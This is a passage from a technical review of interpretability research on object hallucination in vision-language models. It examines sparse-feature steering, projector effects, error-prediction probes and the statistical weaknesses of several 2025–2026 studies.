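The results for visual contrastive decoding raise further doubts about the set-up. This method also uses a noisy copy of the image, but it compares the model's answers instead of its encoder features. It raised average accuracy across the three POPE subsets by less than 0.2 points in Lyu and colleagues' tests, but by about 3 points in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*. The benefit of contrastive neuron steering might also change with a different baseline.

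### Removing and inserting objects

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the ablation or the single-image cases. Xu and colleagues have since changed the encoder's input and replaced the encoder, but they did not use sparse features. Two other studies edit sparse encoder features, but neither starts from false reports that a model produces naturally.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove real objects from descriptions of 100 COCO images. They tested the steering method of Pach and colleagues on every patch and then only on patches inside the object's box. They also tested a version of PatchSAE that they had adapted for steering. PatchSAE uses a dictionary trained on CLIP's patch vectors. A language model compared each new description with the image and with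 the original description.

| Edit | Object gone, no false details added | Object gone, false details added | Object still described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues' method, all patches | 11 | 84 | 5 |
| Pach and colleagues' method, object's patches | 24 | 23 | 53 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | 5 | 55 | 40 |

Editing every patch removed the object from 95 descriptions, but 84 of these acquired details that weren't in the image. Suppressing an encoder feature can therefore cause new hallucinations. The authors saw something similar with their own method, which edits the vectors after the projector. They attribute this to the language model filling the gap left by the removed object with something plausible. A "no" to a question about the fork therefore isn't enough to show that the edit stopped the model from hallucinating, because the model might now describe a spoon that isn't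 there either.

Editing only the object's patches added fewer false details but left the object in more than half of the descriptions. One reason may be that CLIP spreads information about an object to patches elsewhere in the image. If so, ablating a fork feature only where a fork would be could leave much of the false evidence in place.

The 84 cases are an imprecise measure of the harm, though. Kravets and colleagues don't say how many false details the judge would find if the unedited model described each image again, and a false detail need not be an object. They also describe the dictionary of Pach and colleagues as trained on CLIP's whole-image vectors. If they used that dictionary instead of the patch dictionary made for LLaVA, it probably fitted the patch vectors poorly.

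The other study, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026), inserts concepts. The researchers gave two newer models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, a white image, added the direction of one feature to every patch in a layer of the encoder, and asked each model to describe the image. They added the direction to the encoder's original vectors, so reconstruction error can't have produced the result, as it might have in the earlier white-image experiment.

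Each description was tested by having an image generator draw it and checking whether the drawings activated the feature. The feature's activation separated these drawings from random photographs with an AUROC of 0.675 for Gemma 3 and 0.655 for InternVL3. Random directions of the same length and directions from randomly chosen other features did much worse. The models' descriptions therefore depended on the particular feature, although they often matched it only loosely.

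This technique could also check whether a feature is labeled correctly. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which steering and top images gave the most different results. Labels based on top images sometimes named an animal when the feature responded to the animal's background. This happened for 19 to 125 features, depending on the model and on how the researchers marked the active regions, but never with labels based on steering. Steering the supposed fork feature on a white image could show whether the model describes a fork or a whole dinner table, but not whether the feature causes the model to report forks that aren't there in ordinary photographs.

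### NeuronEye edits the language model

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, use a dictionary in the language model, although the title might suggest another study of the encoder. They train it on the image patches' vectors at layer 8, where they also read the vector for the last token of the question. An encoder that processes only images has no such vector. The dictionary's size also indicates that it is in the language model. It has 822.08 million parameters in two matrices and 32 times as many features as each vector has numbers, which works out to 3,584 numbers per vector. That is the width of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two models they used.

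The method groups the dictionary's features into 64 clusters of related concepts. A small trained network picks the five clusters most relevant to the question. The method then strengthens their evidence in the patches where they are most active. On CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 78.5% to 81.6%. Accuracy was 78.6% when features were assigned to clusters at random, so the improvement depends on grouping related features. The other model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, also improved overall, but its accuracy on counting questions fell from 63.3% to 55.0%.

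Yan and colleagues report no results on POPE, CHAIR or any other hallucination benchmark. They mention hallucination only when discussing earlier methods that steer features inside multimodal models. Their results concern how a language model uses visual evidence that has already passed through the encoder and projector, and do not show whether the same edits would reduce false reports of objects.

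## What happens in the projection and the language model

Editing an encoder feature changes the patch vectors, but the projector and dozens of language-model layers process those vectors before the model answers. The representation of an object that isn't in the image, such as a fork, can therefore arise, weaken or strengthen in these later stages.

### How the projector changes a feature

LLaVA-1.5's projector converts each patch vector x with two matrices and a nonlinear function g between them:

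p(x) = W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The function g is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Suppose a researcher raises feature k by a small amount δ, which adds δ times its direction w_k to the patch vector. The output then changes by approximately

p(x + δw_k) − p(x) ≈ δ J(x) w_k

J(x) = W₂ diag(g′(W₁x + b₁)) W₁

J(x) is the projector's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. W₁ turns the feature's direction into changes in the projector's hidden numbers. The slopes g′ pass some of these changes and block others, and W₂ combines the ones that pass. Because the slopes depend on the whole patch vector, the same feature can reach the language model as different directions on different patches.

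A toy projector with plain ReLU shows the effect. Its input has two numbers, "fork" and "table", and it outputs

h₁ = ReLU(fork + table − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(fork − table)

For a patch of table with fork = 0.5 and table = 2, the projection outputs (1.5, 0), and raising the fork value slightly increases only the first output. For a patch of carpet with fork = 0.5 and table = 0, it outputs (0, 0.5), and the same edit increases only the second. If only the first output makes the language model more likely to report a fork, raising the fork value has that effect on the table patch but not on the carpet patch.

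The approximation also fails for large edits. On the table patch:

| Fork value set to | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −10 | (−9, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 100 | (101, 0) | (101, 98) |

At 100, the edit adds a large second component that has nothing to do with the feature's effect at natural strength. A real projector has thousands of hidden numbers and changes more gradually, but the same caution applies to the settings of −10 and 100 in the steering experiments on LLaVA. For an edit of any size, the exact change is the size of the edit times the average of J w_k along the path from the old vector to the new one. For an ablation, that gives

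p(x − z_k w_k) − p(x) = −z_k × average of J(x − t z_k w_k) w_k, for t from 0 to 1

With a purely linear projector, the Jacobian is the same matrix for every patch, so a feature always maps to the same direction in the language model's input space. InternVL's projector first merges each block of four patches, so a feature's effect also depends on the other patches in its block. InstructBLIP condenses the whole image into a small set of vectors, so the effect can depend on any patch.

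### What a dictionary after the projector adds

A dictionary trained on the projector's output describes the vectors that the language model actually receives. It can show that the projector has moved a napkin close to a fork, which a dictionary trained before the projector can't. But on its own it can't show whether the encoder had already confused them. With good fork features on both sides, a researcher could compare them on the napkin patch of a picture for which the model reports a fork:

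| Before the projector | After the projector | Likely source of the false fork |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | encoder |
| inactive | active | projector |
| inactive | inactive | language model, or something both dictionaries missed |
| active | inactive | not this feature, unless the later dictionary missed it |

This comparison depends on both features responding to the same thing. Each dictionary is trained separately, so one "fork" feature may respond to cutlery and the other to laid tables.

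### Changing only the link between two frozen models

Two recent systems keep the encoder and the language model fixed and train only the link between them, so any change in hallucination must come from the link.

*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects DINOv2 to Vicuna-7B, an open language model. A shared sparse encoder represents both image patches and text, and a learned nonlinear mapping adapts the image features to the language model. Another module then adds back some of the original visual information, guided by the prompt. The researchers tested several mappings on 5,000 COCO images using CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with captions written by people.

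| Link | Captions with a false object | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mapping | 23.4% | 0.322 |
| Geometric mapping | 17.0% | 0.397 |
| Learned nonlinear mapping | 13.7% | 0.501 |
| Nonlinear mapping plus original visual information | 9.1% | 0.562 |

With the same encoder, the share of faulty captions varied by a factor of more than two. For the final module, the share was 9.1% with the original visual features and 11.4% without them. Probes also identified objects more accurately from the original features than from the adapted ones (66.6% against 59.8%), and the gap was larger for spatial relations (76.1% against 65.5%). So the adaptation made some visual information harder to recover, and restoring the original features reduced false objects.

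The size of the benefit is less certain. The first two rows come from replacing the learned mapping in a system designed around it, which may put the replacements at a disadvantage. Caption length could also affect the results. In the paper's examples, SAVERA writes "A guitar on a bed in a room" while several other systems write much longer descriptions.

On POPE, SAVERA reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 57.2% to 73.9% for seven other links trained on the same captions. These baselines are weak. The one modelled on LLaVA-1.5's projector scored 66.8%, far below LLaVA-1.5 itself, which was also trained on questions and answers. The paper reports only accuracy, so the improvement could come from fewer missed objects rather than fewer hallucinated ones. It also doesn't test whether any single sparse feature accompanies or causes a hallucinated object.

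Kravets and colleagues use a dictionary that others had trained on a language model's text activations. They train a linear projector both to help the language model produce the right text and to produce patch vectors that this dictionary can reconstruct. Features that already have labels from text, such as "dog", can then describe image patches. This approach roughly tripled how often at least one of the three strongest features at a layer matched something in the image.

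Without the second goal, the text dictionary fitted image patches badly. In Gemma, an open language model from Google, the fit improved only in the last layers, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B it stayed poor throughout. A false "fork" feature on an image patch may therefore mean only that the dictionary doesn't suit image vectors.

The paper leaves hallucination detection to future work, but it reports POPE results for three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA) and three language models. I-JEPA, like DINOv2, was trained without text. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracies and hit rates, and are listed first without the dictionary goal, then with it.

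| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.3% → 3.8% | 8.3% → 17.9% | 35.4% → 11.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.4% → 22.4% | 31.8% → 10.8% | 33.1% → 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.5% → 26.0% | 11.6% → 10.5% | 20.1% → 26.1% |

The false-alarm rate fell in six combinations of encoder and language model and rose in three, so making patch vectors easier to interpret doesn't reliably reduce hallucination. But retraining the projector can change the false-alarm rate by 20 points or more while the encoder stays the same. Some of these changes reflect the model answering "no" more often in general. With CLIP and the smaller Gemma, for example, the hit rate also fell, from 74.5% to 62.4%. With DINOv2 and LLaMA, however, the false-alarm rate fell by 21 points and the hit rate by only 6, so the model became better at telling present objects from absent ones.

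The researchers also checked whether the patch that most strongly activates an object's feature lies inside that object's bounding box. With the smaller Gemma, it did in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2 but only 20.1% for CLIP. In a CLIP-based model, a "cat" feature on a patch of wall may therefore come from a real cat elsewhere in the picture, so it isn't good evidence that the encoder has detected a cat that isn't there.

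Removing objects from DINOv2's projected patches worked better than the encoder edits in the same study. Of 100 descriptions, 47 omitted the object without adding false details, 49 omitted it but added false details, and 4 still mentioned it. When the researchers removed a cat on a couch from an image's patches, the model instead described a person in a white shirt sitting there.

### Correct evidence and wrong answers

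Visual evidence can also reach the language model in readable form but have too little influence on the answer. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested this with construction scenes. Software pasted the same worker into two copies of a scene, near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to judge whether the worker was in danger of being struck, answering only HAZARD or SAFE. The paper reports 355 image pairs, although its counts of accepted pairs (80 and 271) add up to 351.

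| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Near worker, answer HAZARD | 84.5% | 100% |
| Far worker, answer HAZARD | 74.1% | 100% |
| Near version scored as more hazardous than far version | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Near/far AUROC of the model's answer score | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Near/far AUROC of a linear probe | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The worker's position could be recovered more accurately by probing inside the models than from their answers. Distance made little difference to the false alarms. Even for the most distant quarter of far workers, Qwen answered HAZARD 66.3% of the time.

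Zhou attributes the errors to a learned association between danger and workers appearing together with excavators. In Qwen, adding a distant worker to an excavator scene raised the hazard score by 1.48, while moving that worker close to the machine added only 0.62. In InternVL, the increases were 3.26 and 1.03. But InternVL's score was already 4.77 with no worker in the scene, so more than half of its score for distant workers (8.03) came from the excavator, the rest of the scene and the prompt. When Zhou blanked out the task words in the prompt, Qwen answered HAZARD whatever the picture showed, so a bias toward that word is also part of the explanation.

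In Qwen, the near/far AUROC never exceeded about 0.70 within the vision encoder and peaked at layer 21 of the language model. The probes used the average over all patches, which discards each patch's location, and the later layers may have put the worker's position into a form that survives averaging. The later peak therefore doesn't show that the language model added information the encoder lacked.

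On 140 unedited photographs, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probe may have learned the worker's position in the frame instead of the distance to the excavator, because the far worker always stood as far from the excavator as the scene allowed, presumably often near the edge of the picture.

Zhou also trained TopK dictionaries at five points in Qwen: layer 27 of the vision encoder, the projector, and layers 0, 15 and 21 of the language model. Each had four times as many features as its input had numbers, kept 32 active at a time, and trained on activations from about 45,000 images. They rebuilt 79.5% to 83.9% of the variance. Zhou reports these best single features, shown here beside the linear probes:

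| Location | Property | Best feature (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision layer 27 | excavator present | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Projector | worker present | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Language layer 21 | worker near or far | 0.548 | 0.823 |

Single features tracked the two objects fairly well but hardly tracked their relation. Zhou concludes that the relation is spread across many features. The dictionary may also have failed to learn a feature for it, or left it in the reconstruction error. The objects in the first two rows differ, so comparing the rows doesn't show what the projector did to either feature. Zhou intervened on attention heads, individual units and directions in the language model, but not on these dictionary features, so the features' effect on the answer is unknown.

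The link to object hallucination is indirect. In the far pictures, the worker and the excavator are both present, and the mistake is about the danger. The closest case is the scenes without a worker, where Qwen still answered HAZARD 11% of the time and InternVL did so every time, although the question asks about "the visible worker". But a model limited to two words can answer HAZARD without claiming that a worker is present. Zhou asked Qwen directly about workers only in pictures that contained one, where it answered "yes" 61.7% of the time, so there is no false-alarm rate for objects. The study shows that a model can contain usable evidence and still answer wrongly, but it doesn't show how often this explains why a model reports a fork that isn't there.

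### Steering features inside the language model

Other studies look for hallucination features in the language model itself. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, asked models 10,000 yes/no questions, half about present objects and half about absent ones. GPT-3.5 chose the absent objects because they were likely to appear in the scene. For each feature, the researchers calculated

separation score = share of correct answers with the feature active − share of wrong answers with it active

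They call the feature with the highest score the "visual understanding" feature and the one with the lowest score the hallucination feature. Neither represents a particular object, and the wrong answers include both misses and false alarms.

They trained dictionaries at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and used an existing dictionary at one late layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. To steer the models, they added a multiple of the visual understanding direction to the input tokens but not to the generated words. They steered the two LLaVA models at layer 24 for captions and POPE. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and F1 on the adversarial subset of POPE.

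| Model | Captions with a false object | POPE accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2% → 21.4% | 85.9% → 86.4% | 89.0% → 87.5% | 17.2% → 14.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2% → 28.0% | 84.7% → 84.8% | 91.1% → 90.9% | 21.8% → 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0% → 20.2% | 86.7% → 85.2% | 84.7% → 90.3% | 11.3% → 20.0% |

Steering improved the captions a great deal but hardly improved the yes/no answers, and Qwen2-VL's answers got worse. It halved the share of Qwen2-VL's captions that mentioned a false object, but nearly doubled the model's false-alarm rate on the adversarial subset. By the same calculation, false alarms also rose on the random subset, from 5.6% to 7.9%, although accuracy there improved from 90.9% to 92.7%. Correcting the model's representation of which objects are present should have helped with both tasks. Steering may instead have made the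 captions more cautious or shorter, but the results table doesn't give caption lengths.

As with contrastive neuron steering, the implied hit rates vary too much between subsets for small changes in the false-alarm rate to be reliable. For the steered LLaVA-1.6, the implied hit rates range from 94.0% on the random subset to 87.5% on the adversarial one.

Park and colleagues found that steering LLaVA-NeXT corrected an average of 78 wrong answers per subset across the three POPE subsets, 37 from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes". They take this as evidence that steering doesn't favour either answer. But accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points, or roughly four questions in 3,000. If both figures come from the same set-up, steering must also have turned about 74 correct answers into wrong ones.

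The choice of feature matters for captions. Adding the hallucination feature to LLaVA-1.6 raised the share of captions with a false object from 31.2% to 38.0%, while subtracting it lowered the share only to 29.8%. Steering with the three best visual understanding features gave 30.2%, and steering with the five best gave 30.6%, so almost all of the benefit depended on using the top feature alone. This is surprising if all of these features represent visual understanding.

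Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, selected features using captions instead of yes/no answers. They had LLaVA-NeXT-8B describe 4,000 COCO images and recorded its layer-25 activations whenever it named an object. Balancing real and hallucinated objects left 1,784 examples. They compared how often each dictionary feature was active on the two kinds, and chose one "faithful" feature and one hallucination feature.

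The method adds the faithful direction to the image tokens and subtracts the hallucination direction from the words generated so far. It uses the same two directions in both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

| Model | Steered layer | Captions with a false object | Average caption length | Average POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 16 | 29.6% → 25.2% | 165.6 → 162.9 | 89.1% → 89.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 | 49.4% → 41.1% | 83.0 → 82.3 | 85.0% → 85.4% |
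| InstructBLIP-7B | 8 | 45.4% → 38.5% | 92.1 → 102.6 | 85.4% → 85.2% |

Caption length hardly changed in the LLaVA models and increased in InstructBLIP, so shorter captions don't explain the improvement. The caption results are averaged over five random samples of images, which makes them more reliable than a single run. On POPE, the changes were again small and not all positive. When GPT-4o rated answers to varied questions in a separate test, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating fell from 5.33 to 4.72, so steering may harm performance on other tasks.

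Hua and colleagues present the directions' transfer to other models as a sign that they are general. This claim needs more support, because there is no reason to expect separately trained language models to use the same coordinates. A direction that represents hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT could represent something unrelated in LLaVA-1.5. The edits were also very large, at 60%, 80% and 20% of the length of the vector they changed in the three models. Reversing the directions increased hallucination in all three, so the sign matters, but edits of the same size in random directions would be a more informative control.

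For LLaVA-1.5, the edit works best at layer 31 of the language model's 32 layers, which leaves the image patches at most one more layer in which to influence the words. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from editing the generated words rather than from strengthening visual evidence in the patches.

### Suppressing whole components

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, use no sparse features. They work with whole components of the language model: the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They added strong noise to the image tokens, restored one component at a time to its original output, and measured

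effect of a component = score after restoring it − score with noise

The score is the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one. The experiment used 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial subset in each of five models. In each model, between 26 and 48 components had clearly different effects on correct and hallucinated answers. The "grounding" components had a more positive effect on correct answers and were mostly in the middle and later layers. The "hallucination" components had a more positive effect on hallucinated answers and were concentrated in the early layers and at the two ends of the network.

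The researchers then scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components, which reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. They chose the settings on 100 questions and tested them on 400 others, which guards against fitting the settings to the test questions. But the models originally hallucinated on 12.6% to 15.9% of questions, or at most about 64 of the 400, so the largest reduction is based on a small number of errors.

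Misses could also have increased substantially despite the small loss of accuracy. Suppose a model has a false-alarm rate of 13% on balanced questions. Cutting this by 76% would by itself raise accuracy by about 5 points. If accuracy fell by 2 points instead, the hit rate must have dropped by about 14 points. The 76% and the 2 points may come from different models, so this calculation is only an illustration.

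Restoring a grounding component usually moved the model towards the right answer where it had answered correctly, and towards the false "yes" where it had hallucinated. Liu, Zhong and colleagues describe this as a reversal in the component's role. However, they had sorted the questions by the model's answer to the clean image, and any component that carries information from that image would tend to push towards the same answer, right or wrong. The finding therefore points less clearly to the visual input than it first seems to.

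The reversal suggests that the image, and not only the question, contributed to the false answers. The encoder may have represented a napkin as a fork, for example, or it may have correctly represented a table, which made the language model more likely to report a fork. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases, because both the clean and the noisy runs start from image tokens that the encoder has already produced.

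### What a late repair implies about the encoder

Correcting a hallucination by editing the language model doesn't show that the error began there. Suppose a model adds its visual evidence for a fork to its language prior and answers "yes" when the total is above zero. An edit in a late layer that subtracts 3 from the total can change a wrong "yes" to "no" whether the visual evidence or the prior was too high.

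| Case | Visual evidence | Language prior | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fork, encoder error | 2 | 0 | 2, yes | −1, no |
| No fork, strong prior | −1 | 3 | 2, yes | −1, no |
| Clearly visible fork | 4 | 1 | 5, yes | 2, yes |
| Half-hidden fork | 1 | 1 | 2, yes | −1, no |

The edit corrects both false answers, although one began in the encoder and the other in the language model. It also makes the model miss the half-hidden fork. Other methods could also correct errors that began in a part they don't change. Contrastive neuron steering edits the encoder, but it could outweigh a strong prior in the language model by strengthening real visual evidence. NoLan weakens the prior, but it could correct a "yes" that a false encoder feature had only narrowly produced.

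The layer at which a false word becomes probable is also weak evidence of where the error began. Park and colleagues show a caption in which the probability of "boat" jumps in the second-to-last layer, though the image contains no boat, and conclude that the hallucination emerges late. But a language model's prediction of the next word settles in the final layers whether that word is right or wrong. An early error in the patch vectors could persist through many layers before it affects the probability of "boat". Finding the source of the hallucination would require tracing the jump back through the layers, for example with transcoders, which are networks that imitate a layer's computation using sparse features.

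If a repair in the language model separates false objects from real ones better than a general shift towards "no" would, the information that distinguishes them must still be present there. If that information is specific to the picture, the encoder must have passed it on. In SAVE's adversarial results, hits and false alarms moved in the same direction in all three models, which looks mostly like a general shift.

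Zhou tested whether steering did more than shift the decision threshold. Qwen was steered away from HAZARD only when the near/far probe indicated a distant worker. The share of far workers it classified as safe rose from 21.7% to 57.5%, while the share of near workers it classified as hazardous fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. Moving the threshold enough to produce the same fall to 77.5% would have classified only 35.5% of far workers as safe. Without the probe, the same steering did little better than moving the threshold. In these edited scenes, the encoder had therefore passed on useful information about the worker's position that Qwen's answer didn't fully use. None of the interventions changed any of InternVL's answers.

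A comparable test for object hallucination would steer the model towards "no" only when a probe on the patch vectors detects no fork. If this removed more false forks than raising the threshold for answering "yes", while missing the same number of real forks, the encoder's output must have contained evidence against those false forks. If it didn't, the encoder might be at fault, or the probe might have missed evidence in the encoder's output.

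## Whether hallucination can be predicted from internal features

An edit that takes effect only when an answer is likely to be wrong needs a signal that predicts the error. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal in eight multimodal models by training small classifiers to predict, before a model writes anything, whether its answer will contain a hallucination. The classifiers read ordinary dense vectors, so the results show how well the models' internal states predict hallucination in general, but not whether a sparse feature for forks predicts that a model will report a fork that isn't in the image.

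The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks. AMBER supplied 3,926, HaloQuest (a set of deliberately tricky questions) 2,784 and POPE 1,230, with the rest from MME, HallusionBench and MathVista. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference and marked it as a hallucination if it invented something, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. Under this rule, missed objects and arithmetic mistakes also count as hallucinations. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three people on 97% of 200 answers.

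Each classifier received one of three vectors. The first is the average of the encoder's patch vectors, before the projector. The other two come from the last layer of the language model, at the last image token and at the last token of the question. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Encoder average | Last image token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
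| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-VL | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The averages in the paper's text are slightly higher than those in its table, which match the table's rows. The LLaVA row is also uncertain, because the paper's list of models links to LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of LLaVA-NeXT.

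### Scores that ignore the question

The encoder processes the picture without the question. If someone asks whether a picture contains a plate and then whether it contains a fork, the encoder-only classifier gives both questions the same score, even if the model gets only the fork wrong. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current models place the image before the question, so the last image token has the same limit. This may be why the first two columns have the same average and the third is so much higher.

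An encoder-only AUROC above 0.5 can therefore come only from differences between images. Some images are harder than others, for example because they are crowded or blurred. The classifier may also recognise which benchmark an image came from, since MathVista diagrams look very different from POPE photographs.

Kogilathota and colleagues sorted the questions into eight subjects, with average error rates from 5.9% (the lowest) to 46.9% (for questions about video). By a rough calculation, scoring each question only by its subject's average error rate would give an AUROC of about 0.64. The encoder isn't given the subject, but its features can often indicate it when the image contains a chart, a page of text or a famous face. Much of the 0.69 could come from this kind of recognition.

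The paper doesn't give separate results for each benchmark, which would help to settle the matter. For object-related questions, it reports an average AUROC of 0.73 at the last image token and 0.88 at the last question token, but no encoder-only figure. One table lists 3,493 object-related questions and another lists 1,622. Only 3,493 is consistent with the overall error rate of about 10% implied by the breakdown by subject, so the 0.73 probably is for the object-related questions. Even so, those questions come from several benchmarks, and the errors include misses.

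The paper also doesn't mention keeping all questions about one image together when splitting the data. The researchers used 80% of the questions for training and 20% for validation, and balanced only the types of hallucination. The usual version of POPE has 500 images, so among 1,230 questions drawn from it, some must share an image. If the researchers drew the sample at random from one subset, about 86% of the POPE questions in validation would share an image with a training question. The encoder-only classifier receives the same vector for both questions, so it could memorise which images produce errors without learning anything that applies to new ones.

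The effect of such leakage may be small. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors on text-only data with several questions about each scientist, and one detector's AUROC fell only from 0.917 with an ordinary split to 0.908 when all questions about a person stayed together. Memorising may help more with images, though, because different questions about a scientist are not identical inputs. Other studies avoid the problem. *VIB-Probe* (2026), which describes a hallucination detector for multimodal models, keeps all questions about an image in the same set, and Zhou kept the near and far versions of each construction scene together.

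Even the encoder-only classifier with the highest AUROC, 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL, predicts hallucinations poorly. At the best threshold, it caught 38.0% of the hallucinations, and only 18.8% of its warnings were correct. About 6% of Qwen's answers were hallucinations, so among 2,000 validation questions the classifier would catch roughly 46 of 120 hallucinations and raise about 200 false warnings. Because there are so few hallucinations, the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

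Hallucination is easier to predict from the last question token, but the reason is unclear. At that point the language model has combined the question with the image, so the token's vector may reflect a conflict between them. It may also encode the type of question and the answer the model is about to give. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, the AUROC was already 0.86 at the earliest layer tested, before the language model had done much with the image. A classifier given only the question's text would show how well the wording alone predicts hallucination, but the paper doesn't include one.

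### Reading out what the question asks about

A vector that doesn't depend on the question can still be useful if the researcher checks it for the particular thing the question is about. Veikherman and colleagues did this in the language model for questions about colour, material and shape. They converted each image token's vector into a ranking of words at every layer. For a question about a yellow car, they checked whether "yellow" ranked above other colours in the patches that show the car. Combined with a probe for the object itself, this method reached an AUROC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

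The image tokens contained evidence for the right answer in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probe. But these errors concern properties of objects that are in the picture. When a model reports a fork that isn't in the picture, researchers have no marked region to examine, and they would be looking for false evidence of a fork rather than unused evidence for the right answer.

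### Predicting errors from the shape of a computation

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, do use sparse features, but in the language model. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but has a different target. If x is the input to a layer's feed-forward part (MLP) and f(x) is the list of active features, the transcoder learns to minimise

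‖MLP(x) − (W f(x) + b)‖²

A transcoder learns to reproduce MLP(x), the layer's output, from the input x, whereas an autoencoder learns to reproduce x itself. The transcoder's features therefore describe what the layer computes. Researchers can link these features across layers into a graph of paths from image patches to an output word.

The researchers trained transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3-4B, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. They then took 150 of the model's answers to HaloQuest questions, 100 hallucinated and 50 correct according to GPT-5, and calculated five measures of each graph:

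| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers a path crosses | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Token positions between a path's ends | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations (higher means more evenly spread) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of activation in the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The paper reports the last three differences as statistically significant. A logistic regression on all five measures predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.68 in five-fold cross-validation. With only 50 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.59 to 0.77. The paper gives an unexplained margin of ±0.02, which is far too narrow for this sample. Its random classifier scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, which illustrates how much chance can shift the score with 150 answers.

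The graphs probably carry some signal, but the study doesn't establish how strong it is or whether it would appear in another model. The most influential measure, the distance between a path's ends, also depends on the length of the question and answer, and the paper reports no control for length. None of the five measures takes into account what a feature represents, so even a much higher AUROC wouldn't establish whether a feature that represents forks predicts that the model will mention a fork that isn't in the image.

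### Features associated with failures in robots

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, score individual features by their association with failures in models that control robot arms. They study what they call state hallucination. The gripper closes on empty air, for example, and the robot then carries out the rest of the task as if it held the object. For each attempt, they average a feature's activation over one region of the image, such as the gripper, and take the highest value over time. The score is

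association = average in hallucinated failures − ½ (average in clean successes + average in other failures)

A feature with averages of 6, 2 and 4 scores 3, which is 6 minus the mean of 2 and 4. Including other failures helps separate features tied to hallucination from those that respond to any difficult attempt. In simulation, retraining the models to suppress the top five feature-region combinations and strengthen five associated with success reduced the average share of attempts with a state hallucination from 55.0% to 33.5%.

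This failure differs from object hallucination because the object is in the scene, and the mistake is about whether the robot has grasped it. The dictionaries are also in the language model, not the encoder. The paper reports no AUROC or similar measure of how well a feature predicts a single failure, and a difference between averages doesn't show this.

### The missing test

The most direct test for object hallucination would be to check whether an absent object's encoder feature is more active when the model answers "yes" to a question about its presence than when it answers "no". As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have done this. Lyu and colleagues came closest, with individual pictures in which a dog, tennis-ball or fork feature was active and LLaVA reported the absent object. They had the dictionary, model and POPE answers needed for this test, but they don't compare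 the features' activations between the wrong "yes" answers and the correct "no" answers.

The first step is to choose a feature for each object, using separate pictures with and without the object and ignoring the model's answers. A search through 65,536 features for the one that best matches the false alarms would find hundreds of apparent predictors by luck. The score for image i and object o is then the feature's highest activation on any patch:

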